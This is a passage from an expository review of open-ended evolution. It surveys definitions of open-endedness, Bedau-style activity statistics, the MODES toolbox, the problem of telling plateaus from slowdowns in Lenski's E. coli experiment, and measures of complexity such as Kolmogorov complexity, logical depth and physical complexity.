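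This makes "unbounded" a relative term. If the environment is also finite and deterministic, the two parts together must still repeat eventually. The conditions also don't require the result to be useful or complex. An environment that chose the rule by coin toss at every step would normally satisfy both conditions, much as the random walk satisfied novelty and learnability.

### Complexity without a ceiling

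A system with unlimited memory doesn't have to repeat, so its states can become ever more complex. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2018) first defines such a system as open-ended if every state is eventually followed by a more complex one. If the complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, a program that lists all strings of 0s and 1s in order meets this definition. Only finitely many strings can be printed by programs up to any given length, so the list must eventually reach a more complex string.

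Hernández-Orozco and colleagues exclude this program by defining strong open-endedness, which doesn't allow complexity to fall substantially. The listing program fails because it keeps returning to simple strings, such as a 1 followed by a million 0s. They also choose complexity measures that give random strings a low score, so that noise doesn't count as growth.

They call a state adapted if a short program can reconstruct the environment from it, as when an organism's genes, read by the rules of biochemistry, lead it to food. Their main theorem is about systems that reach adapted states infinitely many times. If these states show strong open-endedness, no program can list the times at which they occur. Finding those times is an undecidable problem, like determining whether an arbitrary program will ever halt.

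The proof relies on the fact that the rules, the starting state and the time are enough to specify any state of a deterministic system. If a program could list the adaptation times, then specifying the thousandth adapted state would require only that program, the rules, the starting state and the number 1,000. Everything except the number has a fixed length. For infinitely many positions in the list, the number is effectively random and contributes no structure. The structured part of the description therefore keeps falling back to roughly the same size, which is incompatible with strong open-endedness.

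A deterministic system can be strongly open-ended only if no test can always determine correctly whether a state is adapted. With such a test, a researcher could run the system, test each state and list the adaptation times. This is a problem for anyone who wants to measure open-endedness.

Undecidability is necessary here but doesn't by itself produce anything interesting. The only example Hernández-Orozco and colleagues give, based on work by Gregory Chaitin, evolves programs that run longer and longer before they halt. Choosing between candidates requires knowing which of them will halt, so no computer can run the system. The theorem also assumes infinitely many states and no randomness, so it doesn't apply directly to a real computer, whose memory is finite, or to a population whose mutations are truly random.

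A system that can grow more complex without limit won't necessarily do so. *On the potential for open-endedness in neural networks* (2018) considers a population in which the advantage of extra complexity shrinks as complexity increases. Even a slight fixed advantage for simplicity must eventually outweigh the shrinking one, and complexity then stops growing.

### Omega and random Boolean networks

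In *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025) use the undecidability theorem to look for mechanisms that might sustain novelty. In a random Boolean network, each node is either on or off and updates by a randomly chosen rule that depends on a few other nodes. Biologists use these networks as simple models of how genes regulate one another. An ordinary deterministic network has finitely many states, so it must end in an attractor, either a fixed state or a repeating cycle.

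The Omega measure combines the length of each cycle with the time the network spends in it and adds up the results over a run. A network scores zero in the long run if it stays in one cycle or keeps changing without ever settling into one. The score rises when a network moves between several long-lasting cycles.

The researchers generated 1,000 networks of 100 nodes at each of 18 levels of connectivity and ran each network for a million steps. They repeated the runs with various changes to the update rules. Ordinary networks scored close to zero. So did networks whose rules changed at random each time a node used them, because this broke up the cycles. Occasional switching between several complete sets of rules scored highest in sparsely connected networks, while rules that opened or closed certain responses depending on context scored highest in densely connected ones.

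These rankings depended heavily on how the nodes updated. In the first set of runs, all nodes updated together, while in the second, a random subset updated at each step and the number of connections varied more from node to node. In the second set, switching between sets of rules scored almost zero at every level of connectivity, but context-dependent rules still did best in dense networks. López-Díaz and colleagues also compared each mechanism at its highest-scoring settings, which favours mechanisms with more settings to adjust.

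The connection to undecidability is loose, because the theorem requires infinitely many states and a network of 100 nodes has 2¹⁰⁰. López-Díaz and colleagues call their mechanisms "undecidability-adjacent". They present Omega as a way to diagnose one aspect of open-endedness over a limited run, and warn that their version can't detect new variables because they fix the nodes in advance. A jukebox that shuffled a few very long tunes might score well on Omega for a while without ever adding one.

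### What a set of parts can build

In *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, Momennejad and Raileanu (2026) consider how a system could add to its repertoire. They start with a set P of primitives, small reusable operations such as comparing two things, measuring a distance or retrieving the most similar example. A second set, C, contains ways to combine primitives, such as performing one after another, repeating one or choosing between two. The closure L(P, C) is everything that a system can build from P using C. They define open-endedness as the capacity to search the closure of a minimal set of parts and, through that search, generate an unbounded range of solutions across different worlds.

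This gives them an internal account of what makes a discovery interesting, namely that it expands the closure. A new primitive or a new way to combine old ones can do this. By this standard, progress means having a smaller set of parts that can build more. Momennejad and Raileanu fault novelty search and POET because their agents reuse whole skills in familiar situations without breaking them down into parts that would work elsewhere. As evidence that such parts exist, they cite experiments in which adding a learned direction to language models' internal activity induced specific operations.

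However, an infinite closure is easy to obtain. An agent that can only move left or right, and can chain its moves, can build 1,024 sequences of ten moves and infinitely many sequences in all. The instructions of any general-purpose programming language can already build every possible program, so their closure can't grow, even though a programmer who writes a good library can then build far more in an afternoon. Growth in what a system can build within a fixed number of steps would be a more informative measure, since a useful new part shortens many solutions at once.

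### Hintze's simple system and Taylor's reply

In 2019, Arend Hintze published a system with just three parts, which he said met every requirement for open-ended evolution proposed in several earlier publications. Taylor (2020) describes it in detail in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*. Each agent starts at the centre of a grid and follows a path that its genome spells out in the symbols "left", "right" and "forward". Agents score points for the squares they cross, but a square gives each agent fewer points the more agents cross it, which favours unusual paths. Hintze found that the compressed size of the genomes grew exponentially, and that the differences between genomes from separate runs did too. He measured these differences by counting the single-symbol edits needed to turn one genome into another.

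Such a system could satisfy a list of requirements like the four Carlo Maley proposed in 1999. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) gives them as unbounded diversity, selection, continuing new adaptive activity and niches that arise within the system. On Hintze's grid, uncrowded squares serve as niches, and they move as the population moves. Hintze agreed that the evolved behaviour was underwhelming and concluded that researchers should define complexity and diversity properly instead of pursuing "open-endedness for the sake of open-endedness".

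Taylor disputes that the system met all the requirements, because he thinks Hintze misread some of those that Taylor set out in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2015). One of Taylor's requirements is a medium that allows a practically unlimited diversity of individuals and interactions, at various levels of complexity, but Hintze's agents interact only by sharing squares. The system may also fail one of the four conditions that Soros and Stanley proposed in 2014, which Hughes and colleagues summarise. The third condition is that individuals must themselves decide how to interact with the world, and an agent that carries out a fixed list of moves arguably doesn't do this.

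Taylor's main reply uses a framework from his earlier paper, *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2018). He distinguishes exploratory novelty, which is more of the same, from expansive and transformational novelty, which are more fundamental. He argues that open-ended evolution must explore the space of possible organisms and also find "door-opening states" that enlarge it. Hintze's system can do only the first. Other agents change which paths score well, but Hintze fixed the scoring formula, the meaning of each symbol and the way genomes mutate, so a gene for "left" can never come to mean anything else. In a simulated physical world, by contrast, genes build structures whose effects depend on physics, so those structures can have uses that nobody wrote into the code.

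Taylor and Hintze also disagree about the field's purpose. Hintze considers the complexity of the evolved solutions more exciting than openness. Taylor answers that Tierra evolved complex and diverse programs early on and then stopped innovating, and that this failure prompted research on open-endedness. Reaching a set level of complexity would not explain why systems stop.

Taylor explains convincingly why Hintze's system is dull, but his reply also supports part of Hintze's case. The system exposed a gap in the existing lists, which Taylor filled with a distinction they had lacked or left vague. Somebody could now look for an equally dull system that opens doors. Soros and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by treating open-endedness as a matter of degree, ranging from systems with none of the relevant features to systems that have them strongly.

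### Whether any definition can settle the matter

Stepney and Hickinbotham doubt that better definitions will help. Taylor and colleagues report that Wolfgang Banzhaf observed at the York workshop that novelty must be defined relative to a particular model of the system. Stepney and Hickinbotham expect an open-ended system to outgrow any such model. They therefore conclude in *On the Open-Endedness of Detecting Open-Endedness* (2024) that trying to quantify open-endedness "misses the point" and that researchers should study the mechanisms that produce it. To demonstrate the problem, they applied several measures to eight long runs of Stringmol, an artificial chemistry whose molecules are strings of program code.

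Their objection applies to most of the definitions above. Zhu and Van Roy fix the set of actions, Adams and colleagues fix the rules for comparison, and López-Díaz and colleagues fix the nodes. If a system did something outside the chosen set, the measure would miss it or count it as noise. Hughes and colleagues avoid this by using an observer whose model changes as it keeps learning. But once the observer changes what it pays attention to, its later scores are on a different scale from its earlier ones, so comparing them doesn't show whether the system has slowed down.

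The objection is weaker against a claim that a system has stalled. Showing that a system will never stall requires a measure that remains valid whatever the system does next. But a researcher can show that Hintze's agents have invented nothing beyond turning and moving forward just by reading the three symbols in their genomes.

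## Measuring continued adaptation and telling a plateau from a slowdown

Most evolving systems are too complex to judge by inspection, so researchers usually have to work out whether useful new things kept arriving from only a record of what existed at each moment. Activity statistics are based on the assumption that useful innovations last. In *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*, Bedau and Packard (1992) treated activity as the rate at which a population absorbs useful genetic innovations. Later versions measure how long things survive, so they apply to anything with dates of appearance and disappearance, including fossils.

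### Counting how long things last

The researcher first chooses the components and gives each one a counter. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, add one to the counter at every time step in which the component exists, so the counter shows the component's age. With aᵢ(t) for the age of component i at time t, they define

diversity: D(t) = the number of components present

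total activity: A(t) = Σ aᵢ(t), the sum of their ages

mean activity: Ā(t) = A(t) / D(t).

If a population contains three genotypes aged 100, 10 and 4 steps, its diversity is 3, its total activity is 114 and its mean activity is 38. These figures come from a counter that adds one per step, but *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, which applies the method to a simulated ecosystem, uses the number of individuals in a species instead.

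Age alone is weak evidence of usefulness, because a useless component can survive by luck. To estimate how much luck contributes, the researcher runs a shadow, a second population with the same mutation rate and the same number and timing of births and deaths as the real one. In the shadow, chance determines which individuals reproduce and which die, so a genotype's usefulness cannot help it last. The researcher then subtracts the shadow's activity from the real system's.

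Bedau and his coauthors tried this on Echo, John Holland's model of agents that fight, trade and mate according to strings of letters in their chromosomes. With no mutation, a single genotype takes over and its age rises by one at every step. The same happens in the shadow, so the difference is zero, as it should be for a population that isn't adapting.

The last statistic, new activity, should count components that have lasted long enough to suggest they are adaptive but are not yet old. To find the right age, the researcher plots how common each age is in the real run and in the shadow. Low ages are more common in the shadow, and high ages are more common in the real run. A component whose age is at the point where the two curves cross is equally likely to have come from either. New activity is the sum of all ages in a narrow window around that point, divided by the diversity. In one Echo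 run of five million steps, the curves crossed at 210,000 steps, and the window ran from 170,000 to 250,000.

### Classes from "none" to "unbounded"

Bedau and colleagues used these statistics to define three classes of evolution. A system with no adaptive activity has zero new activity and zero mean activity. In a system with bounded activity, innovations keep arriving, but neither the number of components nor their mean age grows without limit. A system has unbounded activity if innovations keep arriving and diversity grows without limit.

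Many programs can't reach this top class because of how they store their populations. A grid with room for 1,600 organisms can never hold more than 1,600 genotypes, which caps genotype diversity. Total activity can then grow without limit only if mean activity does. Bedau and colleagues mentioned this possibility in a footnote but said they had never observed it. Channon's *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* later reported unbounded activity in Geb and split the top class according to whether diversity, mean activity or both were growing.

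André Skusa and Bedau added another class for systems whose activity grows even though nothing new appears. In *The MODES Toolbox* (2019), Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues merged all of these proposals into one scheme.

| Class | New activity | Activity per component | Diversity | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, none | zero | zero | bounded | Bedau and colleagues |
| 2, uncreative | zero | unbounded | bounded | Skusa and Bedau |
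| 3, bounded | positive | bounded | bounded | Bedau and colleagues |
| 4a, unbounded | positive | bounded | unbounded | Bedau and colleagues |
| 4b, unbounded | positive | unbounded | bounded | Channon |
| 4c, unbounded | positive | unbounded | unbounded | Channon |

Bedau and colleagues call a statistic "unbounded" if its highest value so far keeps growing at least in proportion to time, meaning that this value divided by the time elapsed stays above zero as time goes to infinity. They call a statistic "positive" if its average over the whole run stays above zero.

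These definitions can put a system that slows down forever in the same class as one that stops. Suppose a system produces a lasting innovation at step 1,000, another at step 2,000, and then at 4,000, 8,000 and so on. The innovations never end, but they become so rare that average new activity falls towards zero. The scheme would therefore class this system as uncreative or inactive, just like one that produced its last innovation at step 8,000.

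### Results for programs and for the fossil record

Bedau, Snyder and colleagues had already compared two simple programs with the fossil record in *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (1997). In Evita, pieces of self-copying code compete for space on a 40 by 40 grid, and the only way to do better is to copy faster. In Bugs, agents look for food on square blocks of nine sites. Both populations improved early and then drifted between variants that worked equally well. Total activity, mean activity and diversity showed no long-term trend in either program.

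Adaptation in Bugs levels off because the agents on a block survive by moving around it in a repeating cycle. Longer cycles support more agents, but no cycle can visit more than nine sites. Bedau and colleagues predicted that larger or longer versions of these programs would level off too. Echo allows much richer interactions, but in 1998 it showed at most bounded activity across the full workable range of three main settings. Many of its settings produced no adaptive activity. For instance, when nearly every child mutated, good genotypes disappeared before they could spread.

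For the fossil record, the researchers used families (groups of related species) as components. One data set covered 7,111 families from all kingdoms and the other 3,358 families of marine animals, both from the Cambrian to the present. Diversity and total activity grew faster than linearly, despite mass extinctions. Mean activity rose until the Permian, roughly 250 to 290 million years ago on the time scale they used, and then showed no trend. In 1998 they placed the fossil record, but none of their other examples, in the unbounded class.

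The evidence for this classification is weaker than the evidence about the programs. The classification depends on growing diversity, and some of that growth may appear only because recent rocks have left more fossils to study than old ones, a bias that palaeontologists call the pull of the present. The fossil record also has no shadow, though Bedau and colleagues argue that it doesn't need one, because a badly adapted family would probably die out before leaving a fossil.

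A simple calculation, which is not theirs, shows that without a shadow, random change can look like unbounded adaptation. Suppose each family has, purely at random, a 3% chance per million years of producing a new family and a 2% chance of dying out. The number of families then grows by about 1% per million years, or more than 200-fold over 540 million years. Their mean age settles at 1/0.03, or about 33 million years, and new families keep appearing. This pattern matches the signature of the unbounded class, although no family is better adapted than any other.

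The fossil curves may also come from an early phase of a process that will eventually level off. Bedau and colleagues noticed that total activity in the fossil record resembles the start of a Bugs run, before the agents ran out of improvements. They think life has avoided levelling off because organisms in new niches create further niches. This explanation may well be right, but the statistics are not a test of it.

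### How old components inflate the average

Selection can preserve an existing component as well as spread a new one. Stabilising selection removes any variant that departs from a working form, so that form can last for the whole run. Its counter keeps rising even though it isn't improving.

A single unchanging component can make mean activity grow linearly with time. Suppose a population has ten components, one of which stabilising selection has kept since the start, while the other nine come and go, with an average age of 10 steps. The mean activity is (1,000 + 90)/10, or 109, at step 1,000 and 1,009 at step 10,000. Subtracting the shadow doesn't help, because random selection soon removes that component from the shadow, leaving almost nothing to subtract.

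Channon's remedy was to use the median age, which in this example stays near 10 however long the run lasts. But Dolson and colleagues point out that the median works only while stabilising selection preserves a minority of components. If it preserves six of the ten, the median equals the age of the run. The system will then be put in class 4b as long as some of the other four components last long enough to count as new activity, even if they are only replacing one another. This could easily happen in a stable ecosystem where most species stay much the same.

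*Improving and still passing the ALife test* (Channon, 2003) also criticised how the original method used the shadow. Channon adjusted activity separately for each component and found that Geb still passed. Stout and Spector then tried to reach the top class with systems they had deliberately made unlike life. Channon reports that the revised test resisted these attempts. Simple fitness functions tended to produce either a steady supply of innovations or lasting ones, but not both, because a rule that always requires something new makes earlier innovations useless.

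That result supports the revised test, but only against the systems Stout and Spector tried. Dolson and colleagues, citing Maley (1999), still think it is fairly easy to build an uninteresting system that reaches the top class. Like Soros and colleagues, they treat open-endedness as a matter of degree and ask which changes to a system increase it.

### The MODES toolbox

Dolson and colleagues' MODES toolbox (Measurements of Open-ended Dynamics in Evolving Systems) offers four measures, called change, novelty, complexity and ecology. All four need some way to exclude harmful mutants, which appear constantly and soon die out.

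The researchers use a persistence filter instead of a shadow run. They label every organism at some moment, let offspring inherit the labels, and wait a fixed number of generations. With a filter length of 200, for example, a genotype from generation 1,000 counts only if it has living descendants in generation 1,200. This is easier than building a shadow, which requires the programmer to find every point where selection acts.

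The filter length needed depends on population size. In a well-mixed asexual population of N individuals with no selection, it typically takes about 2N generations for the whole population to descend from one earlier individual. Until then, several lines can survive by luck. Selection shortens this time, so Dolson and colleagues usually found a filter of N generations adequate. The filter still lets through some lines that survived by luck, an effect that a shadow run would remove. Systems can be compared only with consistent filter lengths.

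They also strip each genome to its informative sites by disabling one site at a time and keeping those whose loss lowers the organism's fitness. Two genomes that differ only in unused code then count as the same component. The weakness of this method is that it misses redundant instructions. If a genome contains two copies of a useful instruction and either is enough, disabling one has no effect, so neither copy counts. A fragile genome can therefore appear more complex than a robust one that does the same things.

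Let F be the set of components that pass the filter now, F′ the set that passed at the previous measurement, and S the set that had passed at any earlier measurement. The measures are

change = the number of components in F that are not in F′

novelty = the number of components in F that are not in S

complexity = the largest number of informative sites in any component of F

ecology = −Σ P(c) log₂ P(c), summed over the components c in F,

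where P(c) is the share of F that component c occupies. The last formula is Shannon entropy. It is high when there are many components and none dominates. Counting informative sites is a crude way to measure complexity, as Dolson and colleagues acknowledge.

Suppose components a and b passed the filter last time, and b, c and d pass now, with shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The record already contains a, b and c. Change is 2, because c and d were absent last time. Novelty is 1, because only d is new. Ecology is (1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/4 × 2), or 1.5 bits. If b has 12 informative sites, c has 9 and d has 15, complexity is 15.

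Comparing change with novelty reveals cycling. A population that keeps returning to old forms, like the rock-paper-scissors players, has high change and no novelty. A population preserved by stabilising selection has almost no change, so it does not score as innovative on these measures.

### Tests on two familiar systems

Dolson and colleagues first tried the measures on NK landscapes, a standard artificial problem in which each genome is a row of N bits. Each bit's contribution to fitness depends on its own value and on the next K bits. A larger K gives a more rugged landscape, with many separate peaks. Their baseline had 20 bits, a K of 3, a population of 200 and a 5% chance of mutation at each bit.

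They then made eight variants. Six changed one basic setting each, raising K to 10, lengthening genomes to 100 bits, lowering the mutation rate to 0.5% or raising it to 10%, or changing the population to 20 or 1,000. Another switched between two landscapes every 500 generations. The last used fitness sharing, which lowers an organism's score when many others resemble it.

In the baseline, change was near zero and all but one of the replicate runs had stopped producing novelty by the end, as expected for a search that had finished. A higher mutation rate raised change by 0.80 on Glass's Δ, which measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations of the control group. Fitness sharing raised it by 0.63 and the small population by 0.33. When the landscape switched, change rose sharply, then fell back as the population settled again.

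Only the high mutation rate reliably sustained novelty to the end, and even there novelty was declining. Fitness sharing produced plenty of change but no significant increase in final novelty, so the population was probably revisiting old genotypes, which shows why change and novelty need separate measures. Dolson and colleagues attribute the high-mutation result to drift, which kept new lineages alive for longer than the filter period, so some of this "meaningful" novelty was luck.

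Complexity rose until it reached its limit, the length of the genome. High mutation lowered final complexity by 2.6 on the same scale, because constant errors kept moving organisms off their fitness peaks. Fitness sharing was the only variant to raise ecology, by 0.91. Dolson and colleagues say this gain came at the expense of complexity, but they list only high mutation and small populations as having reduced complexity.

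The other test used Avida, whose programs can earn extra processor time by performing tasks. The researchers compared an empty environment, which rewards only faster copying, with one that also rewards nine logic functions. They ran each environment 30 times at population sizes of 500, 1,000 and 2,000.

In the empty environment, average change was about 1 per interval when the filter was as long as the population size, as makes sense in a world with a single niche, where either a better genotype takes over or the current one stays. Change and novelty declined slowly and followed almost the same curve, so Avida rarely returned to earlier genotypes. In the empty environment, complexity rose quickly, then fell and levelled off, since shorter programs copy faster. With the logic tasks, complexity was still rising when the runs ended.

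These tests show that the measures give sensible results in systems whose behaviour researchers already understood, but not that a high score identifies an open-ended system. Nobody could have tested that without an agreed example of one. The ecology measure also had little to detect, because only one variant in the study had more than one niche.

### What counts as a plateau

To define a plateau exactly, we have to specify a measure and a length of run. The measure has reached a plateau if it stops growing over that period, or if a curve with a ceiling fits it better than curves without one. In a slowdown, the measure grows more and more slowly but has no ceiling. Growth can slow in both cases, so a falling growth rate alone is not enough to tell them apart.

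Researchers have often used a graph to judge whether a measure has reached a plateau or only slowed down, but Dolson and colleagues warn that this can mislead. Suppose a measure grows as the base-10 logarithm of time, adding 1 whenever the run becomes ten times longer. After a million steps it has reached 6, with only 0.3 added in the second half of the run. The line looks flat on an ordinary graph, although it will eventually pass any ceiling. In a short run, it is just as easy to mistake bounded growth for unbounded growth, because the early part of a bounded curve often looks like a straight line.

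Dolson and colleagues recommend fitting several mathematical curves to the data and checking whether the best fit has a finite limit. The older criterion of Bedau and colleagues instead requires growth at least in proportion to time, so the two methods can classify the same run differently. For example, a measure that grows as the square root of time has no ceiling, so it is unbounded under the curve-fitting method. But its value divided by the time is 0.001 after a million steps and keeps falling towards zero, so it is bounded under the older criterion.

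### Bacteria that keep improving

The best-known use of curve fitting comes from an experiment on bacteria. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from one ancestor, and his laboratory has kept them growing in flasks of the same sugar solution. The researchers freeze samples so they can later thaw old bacteria and make them compete with their descendants. Fitness is the growth rate of the evolved bacteria divided by that of the ancestor in this competition. A fitness of 1.5 means the evolved bacteria grow one and a half times as fast as the ancestor.

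Fitness rose quickly at first and then more slowly, as if approaching a limit. In 2013, Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski fitted two curves to data from the first 50,000 generations. One was a hyperbola, which approaches a ceiling, and the other was a power law, which rises more and more slowly but has no ceiling. The power law fitted better. They also derived the power law from a model in which helpful mutations compete with one another and each adds less the fitter the organism already is.

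The following curves, which are not the published fits, illustrate how hard it can be to tell a plateau from a slowdown. The hyperbola matches the power law at generations 5,000 and 20,000.

| Generation t | Power law: (1 + t/200)^0.1 | Hyperbola: 1 + 0.7102t/(t + 4,220) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.385 | 1.385 |
| 10,000 | 1.482 | 1.499 |
| 20,000 | 1.586 | 1.586 |
| 50,000 | 1.738 | 1.655 |
| 100,000 | 1.862 | 1.681 |
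| 1,000,000 | 2.344 | 1.707 |

Between generations 5,000 and 20,000 the curves never differ by more than 0.02, a gap that noisy measurements could easily hide. By generation 50,000 the gap is about 0.08. A longer run helps tell the curves apart, and so does a prediction made in advance, because a curve can fit old data well and still fail on new data. In 2015 Lenski, Wiser and colleagues tested the earlier power law against another 10,000 generations, using more than 1,100 new competitions, and it again did better than the hyperbola. In their warning about graphs, Dolson and colleagues cite 2018 work in which Wiser and colleagues argue that ceilings projected from early data underestimate how far evolution can go.

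The power law's lack of a ceiling may matter less than it seems. With an exponent of 0.1, each doubling of fitness eventually takes about 1,000 times as many generations as the last. The power law in the table reaches a fitness of only about 4.7 after a billion generations. Bedau and colleagues count growth as unbounded only if it is at least proportional to time, so by their standard this would be bounded growth. Fitness also measures how well the bacteria do in one fixed environment, so it can rise without the bacteria doing anything new.

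Dolson and colleagues, however, argue that the experiment shows all the features their toolbox measures. They infer this from earlier studies, including evidence of populations in which different types coexist, some by feeding on what others release. They did not calculate their measures for the bacteria, and they concede that complexity is harder to quantify in a living organism than in a program.

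### What a finite run leaves open

No finite record can prove that growth is unbounded, because a curve that matches the rising one up to the last measurement and then stays flat fits the data exactly as well. Comparing a hyperbola with a power law only shows which of those two fits better, and a researcher has to choose which curves to compare.

Sudden ceilings do occur in programs. In an Avida population of 2,000, for example, the ecology metric can't exceed log₂ 2,000, or about 11 bits. Someone who knows how a system works can identify such limits before running it, and a fitted curve shouldn't override that knowledge.

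A finite record can't prove that a system has stopped for good either. Lenski's flasks had always contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food in the presence of oxygen. For more than 30,000 generations, none of the twelve populations evolved the ability to use it. Then one did, and its numbers increased several-fold, as Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski reported in 2008.

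## Measuring complexity

The citrate-eating bacteria could do something their ancestors could not, but that alone doesn't make them more complex. Measures of complexity give different results even for simple objects, and four examples show how they differ. Two are strings of 400 bits, one produced by tossing a coin and the other by repeating "10" 200 times. The third is the self-copying program with which Thomas Ray started Tierra. It has 80 instructions, each chosen from a set of 32, so each takes five bits and the program takes 400. The fourth is a parasite of 45 instructions, or 225 bits, that evolved in Tierra. It has lost nearly half of the original code, including the copying code, and reproduces by running a neighbour's.

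The crudest measure is a count of parts, such as instructions, cell types or the connections in a neural network. By length, the first three objects tie and the parasite comes last. As Standish points out in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, such counts often don't carry over from one field to another, because most of the complexity may lie in how the parts connect. They also include useless parts. For example, adding neurons whose output is never used makes a network larger without changing its behavior.

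### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes a chosen general-purpose computer U print x and stop:

K(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x}.

A different computer changes the result by at most a constant, the length of the program that lets one computer imitate the other.

The repeated pattern has a very low score, because a program needs only the pair "10", the number 200 and an instruction to repeat. The random string almost certainly scores about 400, because there are so few short programs that fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. The organism scores at most about 400 and the parasite at most about 225, plus a small amount for the print instruction. Kolmogorov complexity is therefore highest for random strings.

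Nobody can calculate K in general, because proving that a program is the shortest would require knowing what every shorter program prints, including whether those still running will ever stop. Researchers instead use compression software, which gives an upper limit. This limit can be far too high for data such as the digits of π, which a short program can produce but in which an ordinary compressor finds no pattern. For small genomes, file overhead also inflates the measurement. A gzip file has at least 18 bytes of header and trailer, while the entire Tierra organism fits in 50 bytes.

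### Running time instead of length

Charles Bennett proposed logical depth, which measures how long a near-shortest program takes to run. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself* (2012), he treats an object's shortest program as its most plausible explanation, and the running time as the length of its most plausible history. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013), in *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, define the depth of x, with an allowance of b bits, as

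depth_b(x) = the smallest d for which some program p prints x within d steps and |p| ≤ K(p) + b.

The second condition means that p can be compressed by at most b bits. This usually excludes a program that simply contains the answer, since a shorter program could generate that answer.

The pattern is shallow because its short program finishes quickly. The random string is shallow too, since a program that prints it verbatim is close to the shortest. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) gives the central column in the history of a cellular automaton as an example of a string that is probably deep. The rule and the starting row have short descriptions, but computing N entries in the column takes a number of operations proportional to N².

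The depth of the two Tierra programs is unknown. If no program much shorter than 400 bits can generate the organism, then a program that copies it out verbatim is allowed, and the organism is as shallow as the coin tosses, however long evolution took to find it. Bennett thinks that even a single DNA molecule contains evidence of a long history, but most DNA molecules are much longer than 400 bits.

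Copying an object hardly changes its depth, so a flask full of bacteria is about as deep as the single bacterium it grew from. Padding an object with random digits hardly changes its depth either, although it raises its Kolmogorov complexity. Bennett also proved that a fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, and that a fast random process can do so only with low probability.

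However, depth is very hard to use. With exponential effort, a researcher can prove that an object is deep, but never that it is shallow. Antunes and colleagues also showed that increasing b by a single bit can reduce the depth enormously. They constructed a sequence of strings for which this drop grows faster than any computable function.

Sophistication, one of the measures in the undecidability theorem of Hernández-Orozco and colleagues, is another way to separate structure from randomness. It splits a near-shortest description into a program and its input, and counts only the length of the program. A random string scores close to zero because its program only has to copy the input. But sophistication can't be calculated in general either.

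### Information about an environment

Adami and Cerf, in *Physical Complexity of Symbolic Sequences*, argue that it makes no sense to call a string complex without saying where someone or something will use it. Their physical complexity measures how much information a genome holds about its environment. It relies on a comparison across a population, because mutation scrambles the sites that don't matter, while selection removes changes to those that do. The formula is

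C = ℓ − Σ Hᵢ,

where ℓ is the length of the genome and Hᵢ is the entropy of site i across the population. The entropy is −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ is the share of genomes with symbol j at that site and the base of the logarithm is the number of possible symbols. It is 0 when all genomes agree and 1 when every symbol is equally common.

For example, a population might have binary genomes with four sites. Every organism has a 1 at the first site and a 0 at the second, while the other two sites hold 0 or 1 equally often. The population's physical complexity is 4 − (0 + 0 + 1 + 1), or 2.

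A population of unrelated random strings scores zero. The repeated pattern also scores zero once mutation has scrambled its copies, unless something in the environment preserves it. For Tierra, Standish estimated what share of all possible genomes would behave like a given organism in contests with 26 representative opponents. The original 80-instruction organism scored 70.0 instructions, or 350 bits, and the 45-instruction parasite scored 36.8, or 184 bits.

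The parasite has that score only among hosts. It can't reproduce without them, so its code contains no information about how to survive in an environment that lacks them. *Evolution of Biological Complexity* (Adami, Ofria and Collier, 2000) makes the same point about *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that causes a pneumonia-like illness. Its complexity is nearly a million base pairs in the nasal passages and close to zero almost everywhere else.

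Standish's run also shows that length can be a very poor measure of complexity. The organisms grew from 80 instructions to as many as 526, but their complexity showed no sign of increasing. One with 397 instructions scored 34.3, less than the parasite, and one with 155 scored only 5.

The formula can overestimate or underestimate complexity. It can overestimate just after a successful mutation spreads, because most of the population then descends from one genome and even useless sites agree. In the extreme case, a thousand fresh copies of the random string would score 400. It can underestimate when sites depend on one another. If an organism works only when two binary sites match, half the population may have 00 and the other half 11. Each site looks free on its own, so the formula gives zero, but the correct answer is 1 because the population uses only two of the four combinations.

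Adami and colleagues corrected for such dependence in an Avida experiment by testing genomes, fixed at 100 instructions long, with up to eight mutations at once. Over 203 generations that included one major improvement, the score of a typical organism rose from 49.4 to 55.0. This estimate is rough, because the gain of about 6 instructions shrinks to 3 if the calculation counts only neutral mutants, not beneficial ones.

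They derive a law from this mechanism. They argue that physical complexity can't fall in a large asexual population with a fixed environment and fixed genome length, because any mutation that destroys useful information lowers fitness and selection removes it. They list several exceptions. A changing environment can make old genes useless, sexual reproduction can let harmful mutations build up, and simple environments produce only simple genomes. Complexity can also stop rising under this law. In this experiment it could never exceed 100 instructions, and it would stop rising earlier if the genomes already held all the information the environment could provide.

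### The assembly index and its critics

Lee Cronin and Sara Walker developed assembly theory to explain how selection could begin in lifeless matter. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Propose a Radical New Method To Find Alien Life* defines the assembly index of a molecule as the minimum number of steps needed to build it from simple components. Each step joins two pieces, and any piece already made can be reused.

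The same definition works for strings. Joining 1 and 0, then repeatedly doubling the result, produces 256 symbols of the repeated pattern in eight joins. Adding the 128-symbol and 16-symbol pieces made along the way brings the length to 400 in ten joins, the fewest possible. The random string has far fewer pieces to reuse. There are so few ways to make 45 joins that only about one 400-bit string in 100,000 could be built with that many.

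The index therefore ranks noise above order, as Kolmogorov complexity does. Assembly theory deals with this by also counting copies. Chance may produce one complicated molecule but is unlikely to keep producing the same one. According to *Тест на инопланетную жизнь без земной химии* (2026), a news report on work at the University of Glasgow, earlier experiments put the boundary between lifeless and biological samples at an index of about 15. Some medicines also score unusually high, because chemists made them deliberately.

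| Measure | Random string | "10" repeated | Tierra organism | Parasite |
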